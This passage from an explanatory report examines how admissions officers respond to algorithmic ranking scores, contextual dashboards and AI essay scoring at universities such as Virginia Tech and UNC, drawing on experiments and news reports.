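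The pattern does not hold beyond that. At four deciles, the higher score seems to help applicants rated more favourably by Model 2 and hurt those rated more favourably by Model 1. At five, it seems to hurt both groups. Judging by the percentages, the university admitted one of about 230 applicants shown with the higher score and 11 of about 230 shown with the lower one. An officer who sees a 9 beside a weak file may well distrust the score, but that should only remove the score's effect, not make a high score hurt the applicant.

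Each row has so few admitted applicants that the intervals are only approximate, and testing enough subgroups will produce some striking results by chance. It would therefore be wrong to claim an effect by singling out the gaps of two and three deciles after seeing the results. But the results at those gaps are a good reason to repeat the experiment, stating in advance that the effect should appear there.

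### Strong applicants and demographic groups

The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle deciles, few of whom get in whatever score the officers see. This could hide an influence on stronger candidates, so Lee and colleagues looked separately at 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. About 9% of them were admitted, more than twice the rate for all applicants with conflicting scores.

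Lee and colleagues report that the average effect in this group was a fall of 0.5 points, but their admission rates imply a rise of about 0.5. The standard error is about one point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 2.4 points. An effect at the upper end would again raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. Two of the results by size of gap are statistically significant. Lee and colleagues describe one as an increase and the other as a decrease, but the admission rates imply that both are increases, of 6.5 and 9.3 points. The check rules out a very large effect on strong applicants, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one than the paper suggests.

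The researchers also estimated the effect for different demographic groups.

| Group | Applicants with conflicting scores | Effect of higher score (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 1,740 | +1.56 | 1.24 |
| Other applicants | 12,565 | +0.25 | 0.34 |
| Women | 4,210 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| Men | 10,095 | +0.57 | 0.36 |
| First in family to attend college | 2,342 | +0.52 | 0.88 |
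| Not first in family | 11,963 | +0.40 | 0.36 |
| International | 3,540 | +0.13 | 0.32 |
| Domestic | 10,765 | +0.49 | 0.43 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, and no group's effect clearly differs from its counterpart's. But the estimates for smaller groups are imprecise. The interval for under-represented minorities is −0.9 to 4.0 points, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on them several times larger than the overall estimate.

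Whether officers follow the score matters when a university chooses between models. On average, Model 2 scored under-represented minority applicants, and applicants who were the first in their family to attend college, about half a decile higher than Model 1 did. The choice of model has no consequences for these groups if officers ignore the score, but if they follow it even slightly, switching to an equally accurate model could shift some places between groups without anyone deciding that it should.

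### The ethics of the coin toss

The ideal way to test whether people correct a bad score is to show them one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review student work alongside deliberately inaccurate marks. Showing deliberately inaccurate scores was not an option with real university applicants.

Lee and colleagues instead used two models, either of which the university could reasonably have chosen. Model 2 had done slightly better in tests but used older data, so nobody knew which would work better in the coming cycle. An institutional review board approved the study, and senior admissions leaders helped design it because they wanted to know how sensitive their staff were to the scores.

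Even so, officers saw the lower of two conflicting scores for about 7,150 applicants. If 0.42 points is the true effect, about 30 fewer of these applicants got in than if officers had seen their higher scores. The figure would be about 75 at the upper end of the interval, and the true figure may be zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that applicants whose lower score appeared "bore a real consequence of the design".

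This kind of luck already existed in admissions before the coin toss. If the university had used only Model 1, everyone whom Model 2 would have scored higher would have received the lower score, and no one would have known. A gentler option was to average the two scores, much as bagging does. Nadia would then have had a 6 or 7 instead of an 8 or a 5, but nobody would have learned how officers respond to the score. The case for the experiment therefore depends on whether the university, and others that use such scores, act on the results.

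### Ignoring the score or discounting small differences

Admission rates rose with the displayed score, whichever model it came from. This doesn't prove that the scores influenced decisions, because scores from a model trained on past admissions would match officers' decisions even if the officers never saw them. The earlier version of the paper presented the pattern as proof that the scores were "consequential inputs" to decisions.

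The small average effect doesn't show that officers ignored the scores either. Lee and colleagues point out that the effect could be small whether officers never look at the score or use it all the time as a rough guide. An officer using it as a rough guide might treat both a 7 and a 9 as "probably strong" and be concerned only by a 2. Either way, officers would make much the same decisions when the scores differ by one or two deciles, as they did for about 70% of the applicants in the comparison.

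If a software error turned Nadia's 8 into a 1, the first officer would not notice and the second might reject her. The experiment provides little information about the effect of such a large error, because fewer than 700 applicants had scores five or more deciles apart, and their results are the most erratic. The paper's earlier version called the measured quantity "algorithmic reliance". The new name is better, because the second officer relies on the score but shows almost no sensitivity to small changes in it.

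Lee and colleagues argue that strong anchoring, of the kind seen in laboratory studies of people working under time pressure, would have produced a visible effect. This is reasonable, but final admission decisions can miss weaker anchoring. Officers who see a 9 might rate an essay slightly higher than officers who see a 7, and for most files that would not change the decision. Two people read each file, so one reader's judgment can also offset the other's. The published analysis covers only the final decision, so it doesn't show whether officers spent less time on low-scoring files or rated them lower before that decision.

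However, the deciles could also affect the order in which officers read files, so the experiment measures any harm from being read later as well as any influence on the officer's judgment. If places often ran out before officers reached good candidates, as Jinsook Lee and colleagues had assumed in their simulation, and officers followed the order closely, applicants shown with their lower score should have done noticeably worse. The experiment suggests that a drop of a couple of deciles rarely loses anyone a place, or at least not through the order of reading alone.

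Conditions at this university favoured independent judgment. The office presented the score as a rough signal of where to direct attention, never used it as a cut-off, and employed experienced staff who were used to exercising discretion. Lee and colleagues think these features may explain the score's weak effect, but they did not vary any of them. The result does not show that the effect would also be weak in systems like GRADE or the Zucker screening tool, where officers may never open the essay that would lead them to discount the score.

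The experiment also does not show that officers were catching the model's mistakes. Both models would tend to give low scores to the kinds of applicants whom past officers undervalued, so replacing one low score with another does not test whether officers can judge those applicants fairly despite a low score. Lee and colleagues warn against using their result as a general endorsement of human oversight. They cite work by Ben Green showing that requirements for human oversight have often legitimised systems without fixing their underlying problems.

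### The effect of having a score at all

Every application in the experiment came with a score, so the experiment can't show how officers would have decided without one, which is what a university needs to know before it adopts a ranking model. The scores might have made officers quicker, more cautious or more alike in their judgments across the whole pool. Any such change would have affected both groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal it.

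Showing scores on a random half of the applications and hiding them on the rest could give a misleading result, because an officer who sees scores on only half the files may not use them in the same way as one who always has them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss this problem in a Wisconsin trial where a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore the scores even when they are available. The trial would then show little effect, although the judge might follow the scores closely if every case had one.

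Raji and Liu describe three ways earlier cases can change a decision-maker's readiness to follow a score. Readiness may rise as scores become a familiar part of the job. It may fall if the tool flags more cases than the person can act on, or if the person sees the tool make mistakes. Any of these violates the usual assumption that one case does not affect the next.

The admissions experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than a trial that hides half the scores. Officers saw a score for every applicant, and both models put a tenth of the pool in each decile, so neither gave out too many 10s. The two models were also about equally accurate, so officers had no obvious reason to trust the scores less than if the university had used only one model. The estimate should therefore be a fair guide to how officers respond to either model in normal use, at least in their first year with it.

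That response may change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 took repeated use into account. They divide the effect of having a tool into the effect of seeing its advice for the first time and the further effect of getting used to it. These effects can work in opposite directions. For example, a new officer might take a decile of 9 in September as a prompt to look again at a file they were about to reject, but by February might skim anything below a 5. A trial that reports one average for the whole season could therefore show no effect even if officers' habits changed considerably.

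Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising officers instead of cases. Some officers would always have the scores, some would never have them, and others would start or stop seeing them at staggered dates. Comparing officers who have just received the scores with officers who have never had them gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new users gives the effect of habit. Comparing officers who have just lost the scores with those who never had them shows whether using scores has changed how officers read applications without them.

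Such a trial would be hard to run in a single admissions office. Each starting date and each stopping date needs at least one officer, as do the groups that always or never see scores. With 12 weekly steps, the trial needs at least 24 officers, and many more for a precise result. Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that each officer at the university in the experiment was responsible for particular regions. Differences between officers would therefore be mixed up with differences between their applicants. The two people who read each file would also need to be in the same group, or one could tell the other the score. Several universities could run the trial together, but none appears to have done so, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 experiment elsewhere.

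## Experiments on how selectors use dashboards and machine advice

The field experiment by Lee and colleagues could not measure the effect of having a score rather than none. Michael Bastedo, who studies admissions at the University of Michigan, and several groups of co-authors have tested what happens when officers get extra information about applicants' schools and neighbourhoods. The information included no recommendation, and officers could count a poor neighbourhood in an applicant's favour, against them, or not at all. Laboratory researchers have tested advice from algorithms, including bad advice, but mostly on students and online volunteers.

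### School data in simulated applications

*Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering* (Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 311 admissions officers from 174 science and engineering programmes. Each officer judged three fictional applicants, all white men applying to study engineering, by the standards of the officer's own institution. Every officer saw the education level of the applicant's parents and the graduation rate at his high school, which was enough to recognise a disadvantaged background. About half, chosen at random, also saw the school's average test scores, the number of advanced courses it offered, the share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, and the applicant's class rank.

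Officers with the fuller data were 13–14 percentage points more likely to recommend admitting the disadvantaged applicant. The other officers also knew he was disadvantaged, so sympathy alone can't explain the gap. Bastedo and colleagues suspect correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute a result to someone's character and overlook their circumstances. For example, an officer who sees only four advanced courses on a transcript may think the applicant lacks ambition, then reconsider on learning that the school offers only four.

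Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualizing the SAT*, tested a smaller addition, the median SAT scores for each applicant's school and zip code. They asked 321 officers at selective colleges to judge four invented applicants, all white women planning to study social sciences. Half of the officers saw the medians beside each applicant's own scores. In the version for the most selective colleges, a disadvantaged applicant had 670 in critical reading against a school median of 430, and an advantaged applicant had 720 against a school median of 600. The researchers also varied whether an applicant's essay described overcoming hardship.

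They expected the medians to help only the disadvantaged applicants, but the estimates were positive for all four.

| Applicant's background | Essay about hardship | Increase in recommendations to admit (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | no | 8 | 0.12 |
| Disadvantaged | yes | 9 | 0.07 |
| Advantaged | no | 11 | 0.06 |
| Advantaged | yes | 5 | not significant |

The results for individual applicants are weak. Only two of the four were significant, even with a threshold of p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The effect was significant at the 0.05 level when the researchers analyzed all four applicants together. The hardship essays made no detectable difference.

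One likely reason the medians helped advantaged applicants too is that all the applicants had beaten their school's median. Bastedo and colleagues suggest that officers may also prefer applicants from high-scoring schools. The same display might hurt applicants who scored below their school's median, but the experiment didn't include any.

### A second reading of real files

In *Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022), admissions officers at eight selective universities reviewed 18,286 real applications from earlier years. The researchers chose borderline cases, either applicants with a predicted chance of admission near 50% or, at the most selective universities, applicants from the waiting list. No officer reviewed an application they had read the first time.

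In each officer's pile, between half and about 90% of the files, depending on the university, were randomly chosen to include the Environmental Context Dashboard, a screen that the College Board had developed. Its main figure was a percentile from 1 to 100 for how disadvantaged an applicant's surroundings were. This was the average of a figure for the high school and one for the neighbourhood, based on data including crime, family income, housing and adults' education. The screen also showed the applicant's SAT score beside the range of scores for the middle half of pupils at the school. Three of the study's seven authors worked for the College Board.

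The table below uses the published estimates to compare two applicants who have the same test scores, sex and ethnicity but live and study in different places. One is 50 percentile points more disadvantaged than the other. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no".

| Reading | Dashboard | Odds of a recommendation to admit for the more disadvantaged applicant, relative to the other |
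|---|---|---|
| Original admissions round | no | 1.35 times as high |
| Experiment | no | 1.73 times as high |
| Experiment | yes | 1.57 times as high |

Officers favoured disadvantaged applicants more in the experiment than in the original round, with or without the Dashboard. When the researchers compared the two experimental conditions directly, they found that the Dashboard had no average effect on how much officers favoured disadvantaged applicants. This estimate is imprecise. For the pair of applicants in the table, the data are compatible with anything from the Dashboard cutting the relative odds by about a quarter to raising them by about a third.

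Bastedo and colleagues think the experiment had primed the officers with a short orientation that stressed the importance of understanding an applicant's school and neighbourhood. The officers could then look for the same information in essays, recommendation letters and school descriptions. The low stakes may also have mattered, because nobody had to find financial aid for the extra disadvantaged students. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since every officer had the orientation and none of the decisions counted.

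Priming would also distort a test in which a university hid a ranking model's score on half of its files. If training on the model taught officers to look for what it scores highly, they would do so in every file, and comparing files with and without scores would miss part of the model's influence.

For applicants from high schools that an office rarely hears from, showing the Dashboard also made the SAT score relative to the school matter more, an effect the average does not show. By the published estimates, it helped applicants who scored more than about 190 points above their school's 75th percentile and hurt the rest. An applicant at the 75th percentile became roughly four percentage points less likely to be recommended, and one 400 points above it became more likely by about the same amount. The researchers found no such effect for familiar schools, where officers probably already knew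 what a good score was. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar schools falls slightly short of statistical significance, so the finding needs replication.

The paper's abstract instead emphasises that the Dashboard increased the advantage of disadvantaged applicants at the four universities with the most holistic admissions, though the estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The Dashboard had no detectable effect at the more formula-driven universities. That contrast is plausible, because some participants later said they couldn't fit the data into their office's formula. For example, a formula that only adds up points for grades and test scores can't include a percentile for neighbourhood disadvantage.

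Even officers who practise holistic review may not use such data. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?* found that officers meant three things by the term: reading the whole file, considering the whole person, or judging achievements in the whole context of the applicant's opportunities. Officers with the third view were especially likely to admit a disadvantaged applicant in a simulation. Bastedo and colleagues report that 95% of officers say they use holistic review, but only 29% read applications in light of the opportunities available to the applicant.

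### Landscape

In 2019 the College Board renamed the Dashboard "Landscape", after critics attacked its "adversity" scores. More than 180 colleges, universities and scholarship organisations used it in 2020–21. Brookings' *Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?* summarises a study of 43 selective colleges that tried Landscape in live admissions. The study, conducted entirely by current or former College Board employees, used data on over 3.7 million applicants to compare each college's first year with Landscape to the three years before.

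In the first year with Landscape, the chance of admission for applicants from the most disadvantaged backgrounds rose by five percentage points. The paper reports this as a 25% increase, so the chance must have risen from about 20% to 25%. The makeup of the admitted classes changed less, because few applicants came from such backgrounds. Colleges admitted 8.7% more applicants from the most disadvantaged third and 2.4% fewer from the least disadvantaged third.

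Disadvantaged applicants' overall chance of enrolling did not change. For example, a college that had admitted 20 such applicants and enrolled eight would now admit 25 and still enrol eight, so its yield would fall from 40% to 32%. Enrolment rose at nine of the 43 colleges, by four to ten percentage points for the most disadvantaged applicants. Most of those nine had also used Landscape to award scholarships. At the other colleges, changing officers' decisions was apparently not enough to change who enrolled.

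The study did not assign Landscape at random. A college that volunteers to try such a tool may have decided at the same time to admit more disadvantaged students, and might have done so without it. The re-reading experiment makes this somewhat more plausible, because its officers changed their recommendations before they saw any new data. But Landscape's users were making real admissions decisions, so the low stakes of an experiment can't explain the increase.

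The effect was larger in the engineering simulation than in either study of real files. Bastedo and colleagues describe the simulation's rise of 13–14 percentage points as a 26–28% increase, which implies that about half of the officers without the fuller data recommended the disadvantaged applicant. New information could therefore change many recommendations. Real files also contain letters, transcripts and the names of schools that an officer may know, so an extra number is a smaller part of the information the officer sees.

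In September 2025 the College Board announced that it was ending Landscape, which had never included data on race. Its *An Update on Landscape* attributes this to changing federal and state policy on how institutions use demographic and geographic information in admissions. TheGrio's *College Board quietly eliminates tool designed to find low-income, high-achieving students* (2025) reports that the Trump administration had recently warned colleges against "hidden racial proxies". Diverse: Issues in Higher Education's *College Board ends tool that helped colleges find disadvantaged students* adds that the tool faced legal scrutiny from Students for Fair Admissions, the group that had won the Supreme Court case against affirmative action. The College Board still gives colleges data on SAT and Advanced Placement results.

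### Advice from algorithms in the laboratory

Dashboards leave officers to interpret the data, whereas a forecast or recommendation suggests an answer. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real MBA students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Others saw a person's forecasts, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's.

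In the classic demonstration of algorithm aversion, participants who had seen a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This finding may not apply directly to admissions officers, who seldom see a model's errors.

The same three researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Marvin Neumann, Susan Niessen and Rob Meijer at the University of Groningen have studied this compromise in selection decisions. Letting selectors adjust a formula's result makes them more willing to use it, but their adjustments can make the result less accurate. A university that lets officers make the final decision may therefore find that they use its model more often but benefit less from it each time.

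People can also readily follow bad advice. In a résumé-screening experiment, 528 online participants chose among candidates for various jobs, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations were racially neutral. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

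Some participants first took an Implicit Association Test, a computer task that measures how quickly people connect social groups with particular ideas. Taking the test made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and job status, so a short intervention can help a little.

The résumé experiment made it hard for participants to judge independently of the AI, because they had no strong reason of their own to prefer one candidate. Following the AI had no downside for them and settled a difficult choice. An admissions officer with a full file usually has other grounds for a decision, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment the officers' judgments changed little, if at all, when the score changed. Near the cut-off, though, an officer may face many files of similar quality, a situation closer to the résumé experiment.

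#### Advice and anchoring

Following a model is not always a mistake, so researchers need a way to tell sensible use from anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes anchoring as giving the model's prediction too large an exponent in an otherwise rational calculation. In a simplified version,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds from the file} \times L^{\beta}$$

where $L$ is how many times more often the model recommends a good applicant than a poor one, and $\beta$ is the weight that the officer gives the model. Say an officer's own reading puts the odds that an applicant is good at 1 to 3, a chance of 25%, and the model, for which $L$ is 4, recommends the applicant.

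| Weight on the model ($\beta$) | Final odds | Chance that the applicant is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 (discounts it) | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 1 (full weight) | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 2 (anchoring) | 16 to 3 | 84% |

An officer who gives the model full weight ($\beta = 1$) changes from "no" to "yes", and is right to do so if the model has evidence the officer lacks. But a ranking model usually uses the same grades and activities the officer has just read. Giving it full weight would then count those facts twice, so the best $\beta$ is below 1.

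Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether the term describes how people use AI advice. The table supports this objection, since two officers can both say "yes" when only one of them has overweighted the model. *Deciding Fast and Slow* addresses this problem by measuring agreement on cases where participants had reason to disagree with the model. Its participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and those with more time to think were less anchored. They were online workers who had seconds for each case, while admissions officers have minutes.

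An officer can also anchor on their own recent decisions. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley give the examples of a decent file that looks excellent after five weak ones and a reviewer who has got into the habit of saying "no". Their algorithm looks for decisions that seem to be influenced by earlier ones and adjusts for that influence. On a large set of college admissions decisions, the adjustment improved agreement with the decisions they treated as correct by only about 2%.

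*BiasEye* (2024), which presents an interface for screening applications, says that the first files a reader sees and the most recent ones can push the next decision in the same direction or in opposite directions. When an office sorts files by score, officers who read from the top down see each applicant among others whom the model rates similarly. The ranking could therefore affect their standards even if they never look at a score.

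### Judges, child-welfare screeners and university advisers

The field studies of other professionals that Lee and colleagues review mostly show more resistance to algorithmic advice than the résumé experiment did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated would have been 20% if staff had followed the score alone, but their own judgment reduced it to 9%. At Georgia State University, where software flags students who may need help, researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly relied on information the algorithm didn't use in about two-thirds of their interventions.

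In the Wisconsin trial that Raji and Liu discuss, giving a judge risk scores for half the cases had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behavior. In Virginia, risk scores did affect sentences but did not bring the gains in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

Like admissions officers, these professionals have training, discretion and information that the model lacks. But a hotline worker may later discover that a child came to harm, and an adviser may see a student drop out. Admissions officers get no such feedback on the applicants they reject, so they have less chance to learn when to trust the score.

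### Conditions that raise or lower reliance

**Time pressure.** An officer in a hurry has less other information to weigh against a score. According to Bastedo and colleagues, many officers read over 100 applications a week at the height of the season. Bastedo, Bowman and Deane report in *The Surprising Factors that May Influence Holistic Admissions Decisions at Selective Colleges* that many applications don't get a full holistic reading. In the engineering simulation, fuller school data had a similar effect on officers with heavy and light workloads. But the researchers hadn't assigned the workloads, and the officers were responding to background data, not to advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* varied decision time directly, but its participants weren't admissions officers.

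The best evidence from officers on the role of expertise comes from the re-reading experiment, in which the same officers responded to the Dashboard for applicants from unfamiliar schools but not for those from familiar ones. This suggests that local knowledge matters more than general experience. If the same holds for ranking models, scores would most influence decisions about applicants from places the office knows least. Past admissions data also include few such applicants, so a model trained on that data may make some of its worst predictions for them.

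**Effort required to overrule a score.** GRADE's reviewers had to do extra work when they disagreed with the score, and child-welfare hotline staff had to make a request to a supervisor. None of the admissions experiments varied the effort needed to disagree. *Contextualizing the SAT* found that officers whose offices require a written explanation of each recommendation had less than half other officers' odds of recommending admission. This is only a correlation, and those offices may simply be stricter. An experiment could easily test whether officers follow a score more when they have to justify departing from it.

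Higher stakes don't necessarily make people use advice better. In one laboratory study, paying people for good decisions slowed them down but didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

**How the office presents the score.** The priming in the re-reading experiment suggests that a short orientation can change officers' decisions, although every participant received the same one. A fair test would give some officers a different orientation or none. The officers in Lee and colleagues' study might have followed the score more closely if the office had called it a recommendation instead of a rough guide.

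*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US that tested different ways of presenting advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some participants saw the advice by default, some had to click for it, some got advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some got none. The advice could reduce common biases, such as anchoring and the reluctance to abandon a losing investment, but how well it worked depended on its design and on the bias. None of the scenarios involved choosing applicants.

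Showing the score only after an officer's first rating keeps it from anchoring that rating, but the officer can still revise the rating after seeing the score. In the laboratory study that paid people for good decisions, participants relied on an AI adviser to a similar degree whether they saw its advice from the start or only after giving their own answer. Hiding the score at first may therefore protect an officer's independence less than it seems to. It would also give the office a record of each officer's first rating, which the office could use to see how often, and in which direction, the score changed it. Neither Bastedo's experiments nor the one by Lee and colleagues tested this arrangement.

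## AI as essay reader and file summariser: Virginia Tech, North Carolina and Syracuse

GRADE and the Zucker model did not use applicants' personal statements, which only people judged. Virginia Tech now uses an AI model to score essays, as the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) did until recently, and Syracuse University is introducing AI summaries of transcripts. None of these tools predicts who will get in, but they can affect decisions by supplying part of an applicant's rating or by selecting the facts that an officer reads first.

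### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech asks for four short essays of up to 120 words each instead of the usual personal statement. In July 2025 Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an AI model would replace one of the two people who scored each essay. The university also now calls in an extra person when the two scores differ by more than two points out of 12, rather than more than four. It had just received a record 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places, and wanted to send out decisions in late January instead of late February or early March.

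The scorer is a large language model. Developers train such a scorer by giving it old essays, comparing its scores with human readers' scores, and adjusting it to reduce the differences. According to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), Virginia Tech used past applicants' essays and its scoring rubric for this training. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) names the psychologist Louis Hickman as leader of the research team and describes the model as "rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness". Neither the FAQs nor the announcement gives results from these tests.

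Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, said in an interview reposted by COWC as *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays* that after three years of work the researchers had shown the system to be "as effective as a real person". For a model trained on readers' scores, this probably means that it agrees with a reader about as well as another reader does. As with GRADE, that would show only that the model can imitate past readers.

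The same interview includes figures of "nearly 500,000 essays" and close to 16,000 hours of reading. The first figure must count readings, since four essays from each of 57,622 applicants make about 230,000 essays, or about 461,000 readings if two people read each one. At Espinoza's estimate of two minutes per reading, that comes to about 15,400 hours. Replacing one of the two readers would save about 7,700 hours, a little less than the "at least 8,000" that Espinoza told Gecker. If one essay in ten still needed a second person, those extra readings would take about 770 hours, though the old system also needed some third readings. Much of the saving goes to the 200 to 300 faculty and staff who volunteer as second readers. Each would get back roughly 25 to 40 hours a year.

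### Close scores at Virginia Tech

The university's FAQs say the AI is used "only to confirm the score of a human reader". They don't explain what happens to the AI's score when it is close to the human one. One possibility is that the office averages the two. If $h$ is the human score and $a$ the AI score, the essay's final score $s$ would then be

$$s = \frac{h + a}{2} \quad \text{when } |h - a| \le 2$$

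and the AI would carry half the weight. The other possibility is that the human score stands and the office discards the AI's. The invented example below compares the two rules, and assumes that when the office calls in a second person it averages the two human scores.

| Applicant | First human | AI | Second human | Final score if the office averages close scores | Final score if the first human's score stands |
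|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 8 | 6 | not needed | 7 | 8 |
| Petra | 8 | 10 | not needed | 9 | 8 |
| Rosa | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the same thing happened on all four essays, averaging would give Omar 28 points and Petra 36, although the person who read their essays thought they were equally good. Nobody deferred to the AI, and the reader may never have seen its scores. A test of whether the AI sways readers would find no effect, because its scores change the totals through averaging. Oddly, Rosa finishes ahead of Omar even though the AI gave Rosa's essay the lowest score of the three, because the gap between the AI's score and the reader's was large enough to bring in another person.

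A few points may rarely decide an application. Espinoza said in the interview that grades, course difficulty and choice of major drive decisions, and that essays add "an additional lens" for certain majors.

Virginia Tech doesn't appear to have published how often the human and AI scores disagree. Such a figure would need careful interpretation. Suppose individual readers' scores for an essay vary around the average that many readers would give, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two readers' scores then has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, two people would differ by more than four points on about 3% of essays and by more than two on about 24%. A model that always gave the average score would differ from a single reader by more than two points on only about 10% of essays, because it adds no random error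 of its own. The new rule would then call in an extra person about three times as often as the old one, which supports the university's description of the lower threshold as a safeguard.

But a useless model could also produce a low rate of disagreement. A model that gave every essay a 7 would come within two points of every human score from 5 to 9. If 85% of human scores fell in that range, only 15% of essays would need a second human reader. To show that the model distinguishes good essays from bad ones, the university would have to report how the model scores essays that people rated very high or very low.

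It also matters whether the human reader sees the AI score first, which neither the FAQs nor the announcement makes clear. The word "confirm" suggests that the person scores independently. But the model can score about 250,000 essays in under an hour, so its scores could be on the screen before anyone starts reading. A reader who thought an essay deserved a 6 and saw a 9 beside it might enter a 7, either because the 9 had anchored their judgment or to spare a colleague another reading. Virginia Tech could check its records for the second motive. If readers were adjusting their scores to stay within the limit, unusually many gaps would be exactly two points and unusually few would be three.

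### A writing score at North Carolina

UNC began using an automated essay score in 2019, before chatbots could write a convincing essay. *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), an article in the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, describes the university's contract with Measurement Incorporated, a Durham company. In a 2018 pilot, the company rescored essays that the admissions office had already scored. UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators to train the company's program, Project Essay Grade. After a second pilot in 2019, UNC approved a model that scored essays from 1 to 4, and it was still using it in early 2025.

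The score measured writing quality, including grammar, vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, told the newspaper that this let evaluators concentrate on what applicants had to say, and that the program's scores were generally more consistent than people's. Readers could override a score they disagreed with. Feldman also said the office didn't use the score to eliminate applicants in an initial round, and doubted that a decision would ever depend on it alone.

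Readers did see the score, however. In The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025), a former student describes finding the score in his admissions file alongside his SAT score, grade average and the office's ratings of his activities and personal qualities. In its 2022–23 guidelines, the office told readers that the score could give them an idea of the writing, but that reading the essays in full would give a more accurate one.

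Presentations from January 2023 provide stronger evidence that the score affected decisions. To meet its targets, the office needed to move 700 North Carolina residents from "admit" to the waiting list or rejection and another 450 from the waiting list to rejection, and to admit 175 international applicants it had planned to reject or wait-list. In the presentations, the office told readers to pay attention to the automated essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing these provisional decisions. This is compatible with Feldman's statement that the score alone would not decide a case, but it means the office directed readers to the score for over 1,300 applicants near a boundary. The documents don't show how many of the reversals would have been different without it.

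Many applicants, parents and students criticised UNC after the first article appeared in January 2025. The Daily Tar Heel's editorial *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025) presented the practice as another reason to distrust the university. UNC updated its website in response, saying that AI provided "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluated every application comprehensively.

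UNC has since stopped scoring essays automatically. A spokesperson quoted in CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) said "the widespread use of AI-assisted writing tools" had made the ratings less useful. The explanation makes sense for this score, because a chatbot can fix grammar and vary sentence length in seconds, so an applicant whose own writing would earn a 2 can submit an essay that earns a 4. If most applicants can get a high score, it no longer helps distinguish between them, and the few low scores may mainly identify students who followed the rules or had no access to such tools. However, UNC has published no figures showing that scores had become more similar, and public criticism gave it another reason to stop.

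Human scores have the same weakness. The Duke Chronicle (2024) reports that Duke stopped giving essays numerical ratings because of generative AI and paid admissions consultants, although its officers still consider the essays. UNC is among the selective universities that have dropped their supplemental essays, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise*. Virginia Tech's scorer looks for qualities connected with the university's mission as well as polished prose, but applicants can also use a chatbot to write a 120-word answer about those qualities, such as serving the community.

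Caltech has instead used AI to collect evidence that is harder to fake. VIVA, its automated interviewer for applicants with research projects, gives no score to the people who watch the recordings. However, its choice of questions determines what applicants can explain. Ashley Pallie, Caltech's dean of undergraduate admissions, told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was "to bring the student voice back into applications".

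### What essay models pick up

In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero and colleagues (2020) analysed 283,676 admission essays and found that a fairly simple model could predict an applicant's gender and household income from the text. Removing names, as UNC did before sending essays to the company, therefore doesn't hide an applicant's background from a scoring program. If past readers preferred essays about sailing trips to essays about supermarket jobs, a model trained on their scores could learn that preference from the words alone. Human readers can pick up the same clues. The finding doesn't show that any university's scoring program penalises poorer applicants, and a university would have to compare scores across groups to find out.

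*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023) made a more optimistic case for such models. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 essays for the presence or absence of seven qualities, such as leadership and "prosocial purpose", the wish to help others. The researchers, including Virginia Tech's Hickman, then trained language models on these marks. The models successfully reproduced the human judgments across demographic groups. Times Higher Education's *Using AI in admissions ‘more equitable and transparent’* puts the full sample at nearly 310,000 applicants.

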